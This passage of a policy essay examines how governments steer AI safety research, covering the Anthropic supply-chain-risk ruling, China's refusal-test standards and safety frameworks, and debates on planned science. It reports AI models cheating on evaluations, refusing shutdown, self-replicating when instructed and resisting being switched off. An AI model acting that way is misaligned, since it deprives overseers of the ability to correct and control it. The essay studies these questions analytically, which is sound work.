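The courts also disagreed about the facts. Lin described the limits on military use as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Washington majority gave weight to Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since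 resolved them. Lin had considered one such refusal, at the CDC, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major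 cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of defence work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

The Washington ruling matters to alignment researchers because they develop the training methods that make models refuse requests. The government can now designate a supplier a supply chain risk for using such a method to block a task the Pentagon considers necessary, even if the supplier has good reasons. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Researchers can still develop and publish these methods, but companies that want Pentagon contracts have a new reason to fund work on refusals that a customer can switch off rather than on refusals that it can't.

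### Did the sanction change any research?

In a section heading among the undisputed facts in her order, Lin wrote that the government's actions "have chilled speech". This supports the view that the sanction affected people beyond the contract talks. However, chilled speech alone does not show that anyone changed an experiment, because a company can stop criticising military policy in public while its researchers carry on as before.

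Fear had not silenced the field completely. On 13 March, ten days after the formal designation, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic. By then, OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon in Anthropic's place. The employees wrote in a personal capacity, which protected their employers from being associated with the brief, but they still publicly opposed the government and supported a competitor.

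The sanction could also have affected research by shrinking Anthropic's budget. The company told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, so it could probably absorb the loss without cutting its safety teams. A small company with one large government customer would have had a much harder choice.

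### Losing access to the models

A government order can interrupt an experiment by cutting off researchers' access to a model, whatever the company's managers want. A Commerce Department order in June 2026 cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and *Science* reported on researchers who lost tools.

But the Commerce Department excluded people because they were foreign users, not because of their findings. Scientists lost access whether their results made American AI look good or bad, so the order did not impose a doctrine. It did leave fewer people able to repeat American researchers' experiments, which could let errors or exaggerations about those models last longer.

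The Pentagon's ban may have a similar effect on a smaller scale. A university laboratory that compares AI models under a Pentagon contract would presumably have to leave out Claude, so its results would not cover one of the leading systems. CAISI still included an Anthropic model for comparison in its July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so the ban did not stop all government research on the company's models.

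### Nonprofits

Procurement rules pose little threat to a nonprofit that takes no government money. But it depends on donations, its tax exemption and, if it studies closed models, access from the companies that own them. A congressional or executive inquiry could put all three at risk.

An inquiry can change research even if it ends without a penalty, as Kempner found among health researchers who kept their grants after the 2003 review. The formal outcome of an inquiry into an AI safety group or its funders would therefore be a poor measure of the inquiry's effect. A better measure would be whether that group and others like it kept publishing the same kind of work.

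Many nonprofits opposed the government in the Anthropic case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, those that filed briefs supporting Anthropic included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Foundation for American Innovation. These groups work mainly on law and policy, and some regularly sue governments. Their opposition is a poor guide to how a small research group would behave if it needed a company's permission to test a model and the company needed the government's goodwill.

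### Is safety coming to mean control by the state?

Michael Gregory, a philosopher at Clemson University, argues in *From oversight to coercion*, an essay carried by the Miami Herald, that the administration is changing the meaning of AI safety without censoring anyone. Officials discredit safeguards by calling them ideological, he writes, so that removing one looks like correcting a mistake. Companies then face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might keep its safeguards if it could trust its rivals to do the same, but none can, and a company that keeps them anyway may lose its contracts. Gregory notes that OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Over time, he argues, safety comes to mean the state's ability to control the system rather than protection of the public.

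Hegseth's memorandum is good evidence for part of this argument. "Responsible AI" had referred to limits on how people build and use AI, and Hegseth used the term to introduce a clause that removed a supplier's limits. The Washington ruling also fits, since it allows the government to treat a safeguard as a security risk.

The argument is weaker as an account of what companies and their researchers have done. Anthropic kept its two limits, although Gregory thinks discarding them was the rational choice. He notes that the company scrapped binding principles in its main safety policy during the dispute, but fear of falling behind competitors could explain that decision without any pressure from the Pentagon. He also cites the closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team and Microsoft's ethics unit, but both closed before Trump returned to office in 2025.

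Gregory accepts that safety teams still do rigorous work and that companies are not lying about their commitments. His claim, which is hard to test, is about whom the work serves. A researcher could compare what company safety teams published before and after 2025, as Rohner and colleagues did with economists' papers, and count how many studies dealt with harm to the public and how many with obedience to the customer. Gregory instead relies on his own reading of contracts and policy documents.

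Even such a count would not show why researchers did the work, because people who fear losing control of AI also want controllable systems. A method that makes a model reliably follow instructions could help prevent a catastrophe, and could also help a government use the model against its citizens.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to pace AI development. People who had come to think of safety as obedience to the state would be unlikely to ask for this, since a perfectly obedient system would give them no reason to slow down. The signatories chose to sign, so they may not be typical of their colleagues, and we can't tell from the letter whether any of them had changed their research. But it shows that many people at these companies could still publicly call the speed of their own industry a problem.

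The White House accord of September 2026 is less relevant to Gregory's claim because it is voluntary, so it gives officials no legal power over what a company's researchers study or publish. A company that hopes for federal contracts may still be reluctant to publish work that appears to contradict what it endorsed.

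## What does China's doctrine of AI safety ask of researchers?

China's binding rules on AI safety, and the technical standards that support them, mostly concern what an AI service may tell the public. The government has also published a series of non-binding safety frameworks that cover far more risks, including AI that helps terrorists build weapons or escapes human control.

All these documents use the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. It can cover risks from politically unacceptable answers, hacked servers and machines that nobody can switch off. China's main standard on generative AI has "security" in its own English title, but its translators at Georgetown University chose "safety" because they thought the text was mostly about accidents and unforeseen problems. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, but the two names would be the same in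 Chinese.

### The 2023 measures

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". These twelve values, which include prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness, are too general for an engineer to build from. The article is more specific about what services must not generate, including incitement to subvert the state, material that harms the nation's image, and "fake and harmful information". It also requires developers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property, which many other governments require too.

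A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. Inspectors can ask a company to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. If a company refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend the service.

Article 2 of the measures exempts universities, companies and other bodies that develop or study generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A university team studying the effects of political training would still have to obey other Chinese laws on speech, and it would work under the same university party committees that now direct sociologists' deans.

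### How a value becomes a test

TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, turned the measures into requirements a company could test. It published its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) in February. A national standard based on that document, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five categories and sets minimum numbers of questions and keywords for each.

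| Category | Risks | Test questions per risk | Must-refuse questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 20 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | – | – |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | 20 | – | – |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | – | – |

The developer first writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Staff ask the model at least 1,000 of them and read the answers. The developer then repeats the test, using software that looks for keywords or classifies text to check the answers. Each time, at least 90 percent of the answers must contain none of the risks.

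The developer next tests the model's refusals by writing at least 500 questions that it must refuse and 500 that it must answer, then trying at least 300 of each. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The questions it must answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health, so a model that avoids politics altogether will fail. For example, it might have to explain how the National People's Congress works but refuse to write a leaflet calling for its overthrow.

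A company also may not collect training data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". Staff must then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

The pass marks apply to the whole test, not to each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes 50 on gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could get all of these wrong and still pass, because the standard allows 100 failures. The same is true of questions about subversion, so the test as written is a looser political filter than its detail suggests.

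The test is also fairly easy to prepare for. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the May 2024 draft, points out that the required tests involve plain questions and answers. Nobody has to try to trick the model into breaking its rules, as an AI safety researcher normally would. But companies must also monitor what users type and can suspend people who keep asking for forbidden material.

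### Are the real numbers much higher?

Some accounts give far larger figures. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, repeat a 2024 report that the CAC requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. They add that about half of the refusal prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The written standard requires only 2,000 test questions and 500 refusals, as the February 2024 document did, so the reported numbers are at least ten times the official minimum. They could still describe what officials ask for in practice, because the standard is only recommended and the authorities run their own tests before they let a company release a model. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that helps others comply, says provincial offices of the CAC often demand more than the standard does. According to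 Bit Wise, NetEase advises clients to write 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent.

NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to recommend thorough preparation, but its highest figure is only half the lowest in the range that Ball and Hackemann repeat. The safest conclusion is that officials probably want more than the published minimum, and that the figure of 20,000 or more describes reported practice, not a published rule.

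Companies may also do less than they claim. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing, cited by Bit Wise, thinks some companies hide unsuitable training data from regulators. CSET, the Georgetown centre that translated the standard, says in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* that it is unsure how far companies will follow the guidelines as they rush to release new models. Developers submit their question banks to the authorities, so outsiders have little chance to check.

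### What this asks of alignment researchers

To meet these requirements, a company needs people who know how to make a model comply. They write the questions, train the classifiers and label examples of good and bad answers. Much of this is ordinary alignment work, and the same methods would work equally well to stop a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Both tasks count as *anquan* under the standard, which lists prohibited political content in detail but omits instructions for making chemical weapons.

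Companies can argue with regulators about some of the doctrine. In April 2024 Alibaba published an article asking for a "more open attitude" to training data, with more of the controls applied to a model's answers instead, a change that saves money. The article accepted national security, personal information and trade secrets as red lines, and it did not dispute what should be censored.

Academic researchers have built tests of Chinese values too. *CVC* (2025), by Wu, Shen and colleagues, describes a collection of more than 250,000 "value rules" derived from 12 core values, which are arranged in three groups as in the party's list. Yi Zeng, a Beijing scientist who warned the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction, co-wrote the paper. The team fairly objects that existing tests have a Western bias. But a good score on such a benchmark shows that a model agrees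 with the list, and it would take a survey to find out whether Chinese people agree with it.

*Flames* (2023), by Huang, Liu and colleagues at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, is less closely tied to official wording. It tests models on fairness, legality, data protection and other criteria, including Chinese moral ideas such as harmony. Its deliberately deceptive prompts made it a harder test than the one in the standard. Anthropic's Claude, an American model, performed best, with 63 percent of its answers harmless, which suggests that the benchmark was not designed to favor Chinese models.

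The party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, also compiled a "mainstream values corpus" for training models, and in May 2024 the CAC revealed plans for a chatbot based partly on Xi Jinping's political philosophy, according to Ball and Hackemann. A company whose licence depends on the CAC has a stronger reason to accept such a corpus than a university team, which can decline to use it.

### Catastrophic risk in official documents

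The February 2024 requirements contained one sentence on the dangers that worry many AI safety researchers. In it, TC260 told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test to this instruction. The May 2024 draft of the national standard left the sentence out, and the final version does not mention self-replication or weapons either.

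The subject soon reappeared in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (September 2024), the first of three annual frameworks. The drafters may have decided that a standard on what chatbots say was the wrong place for it, although the change looks like a demotion.

The second version, in September 2025, went much further. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its warning that extremists could use AI to gain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second version proposes keeping sensitive material about these weapons out of training data. It also recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Other risks it covers include unemployment, emotional dependence on chatbots and the spread of flaws from open-weight models, which Chinese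 companies release in large numbers.

In 2026 officials wrote more about control of AI. Guidelines summarised in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) make human control a minimum requirement and list "knowledge production" among the key settings where it matters. In May the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy that identified "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety.

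TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September. Its preface warns that AI has begun to show signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed their ability to predict and control it. The framework includes guidelines for people who develop models and algorithms, and a long appendix on managing agents. It also makes promoting innovation the "first priority". Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped draft the framework under the CAC's guidance.

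OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, notes that the framework cites cases of models that cheated on evaluations and refused commands to shut down. According to the commentary, the framework also lists threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare" as risks, and classes supply disruptions caused by foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. A researcher could study any one of these, but listing them together lets officials present a trade grievance and a model that refuses to shut down as parts of the same scientific subject.

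### Scientists who work on both

Some of the people who write China's content rules also worry about catastrophe. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued in a commentary for the CAC's website that the 2025 framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily reports. Someone of the same name, almost certainly him, appears among the main drafters of the national standard with its 31 content risks and among the developers of *Flames*. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, welcomed the 2025 framework for bringing "existential risks" into policy, according to Sheehan and Singer. His name is also on the February 2024 requirements.

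The standard's drafters also include a Pan Xudong and a Yang Min. Two Fudan scientists with those names published a widely discussed study of self-replication with Dai and Fan in December 2024. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* reported that AI systems built on two open-weight models could create working copies of themselves. A model from the American company Meta succeeded in half of the trials, and one from China's Alibaba in 90 percent. The team gave the models tools and told them to replicate, so the result does not show that a model would try this unprompted. Even with that limit, the scientists had published a finding that was unflattering to a leading Chinese company.

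Some prominent Chinese scientists make the same case abroad. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, has joined Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio in calling for international limits on dangerous systems. Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, works on AI safety full time. Its founder, Brian Tse, told Outlook India that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

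China's nearest equivalent to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that appeared publicly around the Paris summit of February 2025. It has no testing role like UK AISI's, and its name places development beside safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new international AI organisation would replace it as China's main body for AI safety, while the CAC kept control of domestic rules. If that is right, the association is a weak guide to what Chinese researchers are allowed to study.

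### Has the doctrine narrowed the field or made room in it?

On one reading, official doctrine is reducing alignment to political reliability. The strongest evidence is the difference between what companies must do and what they are only advised to do, since engineers tend to work on what their employer has to prove. A developer has to show regulators that its chatbot refuses hundreds of questions, most of them likely to be about politics or discrimination, but the standard has no pass mark for deception or help with weapons. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules and doubt this will change.

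On the other reading, official approval since 2024 has given researchers room to study catastrophic risk. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Two weeks earlier a senior CAC official had warned of models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. A scientist who wants to study such a model can now cite these official statements, which offer much stronger support than the Mao quotations Chinese physicists used to defend their straton model.

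Official approval of a research topic is easier to document than funding for it. The frameworks show which topics officials consider respectable, but they contain no research budgets, and a scientist may work on loss of control with money meant for something else. According to Sheehan and Singer, Chinese evaluation of frontier risks still lagged behind American work in late 2025.

Both readings are probably right, but about different parts of alignment research. In China, how to make a system obey its designers is an open question that the government increasingly wants answered, but there is already an official answer to whose values the system should follow. Sheehan and Singer suggest that the party is comfortable with this combination because an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

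Identifying the topics that Chinese researchers don't study would help to test this. Foreign researchers have published several studies of how Chinese models avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and CAISI counted party narratives in DeepSeek's answers. If scientists at Chinese universities publish freely on self-replication but never measure how political training affects a model's accuracy on Chinese history, lack of interest would be a poor explanation. The same would be true if they never study how a government might use obedient AI against its own citizens. Papers by Chinese scientists who have moved abroad would make a useful comparison, because those scientists have the same education and language but don't face the same pressure.

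Analysts could also sort grants by topic. If awards for loss-of-control research have grown faster since 2024 than awards for AI research in general, that would support the more hopeful reading. If the new money went mostly to classifiers and value benchmarks, the frameworks' warnings would look more like diplomacy.

The answer may come sooner from the mandatory standard on agents. If it requires developers to test whether an agent can leave its sandbox or resist shutdown, and sets a pass mark, Chinese companies will need people who study loss of control as much as they now need people who write refusal questions.

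## When may a government direct safety research?

China's planned standard on AI agents would direct safety research, and few researchers object to this kind of direction. British scientists argued in the 1930s and 1940s about how far a government should direct research. Many of them admired Soviet planning at the time, though they knew little about it.

### Bernal's case for planning

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a Marxist, made the best-known case for planned science in his 1939 book *The Social Function of Science*. He had outlined the argument in a 1938 essay of the same title. He argued that hunger, disease and war persisted because people were tied to outdated political and economic systems, and that science could help end all three if societies deliberately put it to that use. Leaving valuable research unfunded, he wrote, was "but one step removed from the starving of man".

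Bernal also thought that unplanned science was less free than it looked. Occam's Typewriter's *How Much Does the Scientific Ecosystem Change over Time?* (2025) quotes his complaint that a branch of research got help when "somebody who knows the Prime Minister" suggested it. The public can read and criticise a published plan, but not a private conversation.

He did not want officials to dictate results. He wrote that scientists worked together by "not orders, but advice", and that facts "cannot be forced to our desires". According to a 1949 review in The Spectator, he later held that research had to be planned centrally "but democratically". He described techniques that any government could use to direct science, but assumed that only a socialist one would choose to, according to The New York Review of Books. By the mid-1950s most industrialised countries were using them.

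Bernal's plan did not protect against planners who ignored the advice. His own career shows how serious this gap was. Verso Books' *Red Scientist* mentions his accommodations with Stalinism, and in 1949, a year after the Soviet ban on genetics, he published a defence of Lysenko.

### Polanyi's reply

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester, visited the Soviet Union in 1935. Nikolai Bukharin told him there that the distinction between pure and applied science existed only because of conflicts within capitalist society, as Fehér recounts in *Science and Liberalism*. Polanyi spent much of the next three decades arguing against this view.

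His fullest reply is *The Republic of Science* (1962). He compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next step it makes possible. A director who told each helper where to work would limit the team to what one person could see. Scientists coordinate the same way by responding to each other's published results, so nobody needs to direct them.

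Polanyi also argued that planners can't know which research will prove useful. In January 1945 the BBC asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell about practical uses of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. He concluded that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

Polanyi thought Britain had already tested central direction of research. In 1945 a government grants committee asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped to compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The society's seven recommendations for new research schools, sent to universities a year later, had almost no effect. He took this as proof that a central authority cannot improve on universities that simply appoint the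 most distinguished candidates. But the society had no money to offer and no power over appointments, so the episode shows only that recommendations alone have little effect.

Fehér finds two gaps in Polanyi's argument. His jigsaw analogy shows that outside direction is unnecessary, but not that it is harmful. He also assumed a sharp division between pure and applied science without proving it. She cites work by the sociologist Robert Merton showing that military and commercial problems helped the development of Newton's theory of gravitation. The story about the bomb has a similar weakness, because when Polanyi and Russell could not name a use for relativity in January 1945, physicists in a secret government programme were already building the bomb.

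Polanyi's argument also leaves out the work of industrial and government laboratories, where much AI safety research takes place. He said he had "merely set aside" that work. He accepted public money for universities if scientists decided how to distribute it, and he allowed that scientists might willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency.

He acknowledged that this gave scientists power over each other. Journals reject papers that seem implausible, and he admitted that scientific opinion might suppress original work for a time. "But these risks have to be taken," he wrote, to keep out cranks. A field's leaders could therefore impose a doctrine without help from the state.

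### Merton's norms and Kitcher's citizens

In a 1942 essay, Merton described four norms that he thought made science trustworthy:

- universalism, or judging a claim without regard to its author's race, nationality or politics
- communism, by which he meant sharing findings as common property
- disinterestedness, or having colleagues check each other's work so that nobody gains by bending results
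- organised scepticism, or examining every claim, including those that a church or government considers settled

The norms explain what was wrong with "Aryan physics", which violated the first, and with Lysenko's victory, which ended the fourth. But a government could set a field's entire agenda without violating any of them, so they do not settle who should choose the research questions.

Merton's list of norms is also doubtful as a description of scientists. In the early 1970s Ian Mitroff interviewed 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks. Many thought stubborn commitment to one's own theories was useful, and some defended secrecy. The norms are safer to use as standards for institutions than as a guide to how individual scientists behave.

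In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposes that citizens' informed preferences should determine which questions scientists study, and that evidence should determine the answers. He imagines representatives of every part of society who learn what research could achieve, listen to each other's needs and revise their preferences before agreeing on an agenda. He calls science "well ordered" when its agenda matches what these representatives would have chosen. He uses this standard rather than an ordinary vote because voters may not know what research could achieve.

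No country has held such a discussion, and someone would have to teach the representatives the science. Whoever chose the teachers could largely set the agenda. This is a particular problem for AI safety because experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems.

Questions and answers are also harder to separate than Kitcher suggests. Suppose an AI agent ignores an order to stop in 3 of 1,000 tests. An agency worried about catastrophe might call the agent unsafe, while one worried about losing a market might call it reliable. They have the same evidence but disagree about how much failure is acceptable, which is partly a political judgement. The division can still work if researchers publish the 3 failures and officials separately publish the limit they applied.

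### The case for direction

Taxpayers who fund research can fairly claim some say in its purpose. Their claim is strong in AI safety because companies have good reason to study failures that drive away customers, but less reason to study harm to people who never use their products. A government that leaves the agenda to scientists and companies is still choosing who sets priorities.

Some findings are also dangerous to publish. In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December a US government advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The following March it reviewed revised papers and recommended publishing both, though its members were divided over one of them. The journals printed them in full. The episode is encouraging because the board gave its reasons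 in public and changed its mind after a few months.

Aviation shows that official safety science can work well over decades. American regulators require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they usually take to mean about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers must satisfy this official doctrine whether or not they agree with it.

The accuracy of official doctrine depends on people who can contradict it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes but does not write the rules. Congress separated it completely from the Transportation Department in a 1974 law. The board publishes its recommendations, and the department has to answer them in writing. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the board criticised the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a particular malfunction.

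Aviation officials can learn from the wreckage and flight recorders of past crashes. Officials who oversee AI know much less about what a serious loss of control would look like, so a mistaken official assumption could last longer. Independent investigators are therefore more important for AI than for aircraft.

### Was earlier American policy a doctrine too?

Many conservatives say that the US government had an official doctrine of AI safety before Trump returned to office. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI supports their claim. It stated that AI policies must be consistent with his administration's dedication to "advancing equity and civil rights", and it told NIST to develop guidelines for safe AI. Outside AI, applicants for most research grants from the Energy Department's Office of Science had to submit a plan for promoting equity and inclusion from 2023, and reviewers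 scored it.

In a December 2024 staff report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee made the more serious accusation that the administration was trying to control AI to suppress speech. An earlier report had criticised National Science Foundation grants for tools to deal with misinformation. Hageman, a Republican member of the subcommittee behind both reports, summarises them in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. She writes that universities and nonprofits received multimillion-dollar grants for tools that could restrict some viewpoints and promote others, and quotes the allegation that the foundation made a "years-long, intentional effort" to hide its role.

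In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies shaping public rules to their own advantage. In his account, a company exaggerates the danger so that governments will pass laws its smaller rivals can't afford to obey. This differs from the capture of a research field, but one could lead to the other if a company or its allies funded only alarming studies.

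One reply is that concern for AI safety did not begin with Biden. *OSTP's Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* (Khosla, Fisher and Randolph, 2025) traces American policy back to the Obama administration and notes that Trump's first administration prohibited federal agencies from using unsafe AI systems and backed international principles on AI. This history weakens the claim that safety was a partisan invention, but it doesn't show that a doctrine is correct, since both parties could be wrong.

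The reply to Sacks is stronger, at least for the 2023 order. The order's main reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time, so it seems an unlikely way to burden small companies. Sacks was complaining mainly about state laws, though. A large company can also profit from a rule whether or not the danger is real, which is a good reason to check its evidence. The same goes for officials who, like Sacks, came to government from technology investing.

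The misinformation grants are evidence of steering. To show capture, critics would need to find that the foundation punished researchers who reported that the tools were useless or unfair. If the foundation hid its role, that was a serious fault in itself, because the public could not debate a priority it did not know about.

Records could settle part of the dispute by showing whether officials asked for particular findings. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST for the AI Safety Institute's messages to its consortium members from January 2023 to Trump's inauguration that mentioned terms such as "misinformation" or "harmful bias". The request is not evidence that officials asked for particular findings. A group on the other side could request later messages about "ideological bias".

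The critics' own remedies need the same scrutiny. The House report recommended that the government stop funding "censorship-related research". In April 2025 the National Science Foundation announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if the results could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. Protecting speech is a legitimate goal, but a rule based on how others might use a finding can exclude almost any study of misinformation.

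Opponents of deregulation can be just as selective. Khosla and colleagues object that the White House science office advanced "predetermined deregulatory conclusions" by asking the public which regulations hinder AI. They have a point, but their alternative, collecting evidence on the risks of "unregulated AI", is slanted the other way. A fairer request would cover both how each rule hinders AI and what harm it prevents.

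Politicians also find this kind of pressure easier to see when their opponents apply it. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, represented the state in a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19. According to FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech*, he later threatened to investigate OpenAI because ChatGPT had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE wants a law requiring federal officials to disclose such contacts with companies, whichever party is in power.

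The Biden administration had an official safety doctrine and steered research towards it, and the Trump administration has done the same with a different doctrine. The accusations against the Biden policy do not establish that officials decided a scientific answer in advance.

### Four tests

The arguments over planned science suggest four practical tests for telling steering from capture.

1. Do officials fix the answers or only the questions? NIST's 2025 request to reduce "ideological bias" fixed part of the answer.
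2. May researchers publish unwelcome results? Any limit should apply equally to alarming and reassuring findings.
3. Do people lose their posts for incompetence, a conflict of interest or their opinions? Officials can use either of the first two as a pretext, so it helps to check whether they apply the same rule to people who agree with them. If a past job at an AI company disqualifies a critic, it should disqualify a supporter too.
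4. Are the reasons public, and can researchers appeal to someone who did not make the decision?

A single bad answer does not prove capture. Officials sometimes have to keep a reason secret, for example, in which case an independent judge or panel can examine it in private. The tests also can't reveal projects that scientists never proposed.

Two invented cases show how the tests work. In the first, a university team finds a short prompt that gets several public AI models to give usable instructions for making a nerve agent. A security agency orders the team to withhold the paper for 90 days while the companies fix the flaw. In the second, a funding agency forbids its grant holders to use the phrase "loss of control" in applications, reports or papers. The agency suggests "unplanned operation" instead and lets every project continue.

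| Test | Hold on one paper | Ban on a term |
|---|---|---|
| Answers or questions? | The finding stays as written | Authors must describe some findings in milder words |
| Unwelcome results? | The team may announce the flaw now and publish the details after 90 days | Authors may publish, but only without the phrase |
| Removal of staff? | None | Grant holders who use the phrase lose their funding |
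| Reasons and appeal? | Written reasons, and a panel with outside scientists | Neither |

The hold places a heavier immediate burden on the researchers, who lose three months and perhaps credit for the discovery. But when the hold ends, anyone can read the paper and check the result.

The ban bars each author from using only three words, but it affects the whole field for as long as it lasts. "Unplanned operation" could describe either a program that crashes or an agent that resists being switched off, so a team that observed such resistance would have to report it in language that makes it sound routine. Anyone who searched for the old phrase would find fewer papers each year and might conclude that scientists had stopped worrying. Rewording similarly hid sexuality research from searches of the NIH's grant database.

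Small changes to the rules could reverse these judgements. If the agency kept renewing the hold, or imposed holds only on papers about American models, the security justification would start to look like an excuse. The reported halt at CAISI in 2026 raises this concern because officials published no end date. The ban would be nearly harmless if it covered only the agency's own forms and left scientists free to write what they liked in their papers.

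Even a justified ban can defeat its purpose. Kitcher thinks scientists sometimes have a moral duty not to pursue research that would harm disadvantaged people, but he opposes official bans on it, partly because the public would suspect the authorities of hiding an unwelcome truth. A funding agency that banned "loss of control" to prevent panic would run the same risk, because people who had never worried about the subject might reasonably wonder what the agency knew.

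## How exposed is alignment research, and what would protect it?

Alignment research is easier to capture than most engineering, because people disagree about what its central terms mean and a few companies control the systems it studies. But no single government controls its funding, jobs and publishing, so it is harder to capture than Soviet genetics or Chinese sociology was.

### Who decides what counts as harm?

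Whoever defines "harmless" and "good values" has a large influence on the results of alignment research, because researchers can't test a model for either the way engineers can test a beam by loading it until it breaks.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. He writes that developers' usual ideas of harm stress fairness and inclusion and leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives value more. He thinks honesty also makes a model lean left, because it commits the model to the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change.

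Hagendorff is right that developers choose which harms count. But if a model's political lean comes from those choices, it isn't inevitable. A developer could also count harm to unborn children or to religious communities, and a model trained to avoid those harms would lean differently. Hagendorff also claims that researchers who treat a left-wing lean as a problem are "actively arguing against AI alignment". An official who adopted that view could discourage research on left-wing bias in the name of safety, much as NIST in 2025 stopped encouraging its partners to work on racial and gender bias.

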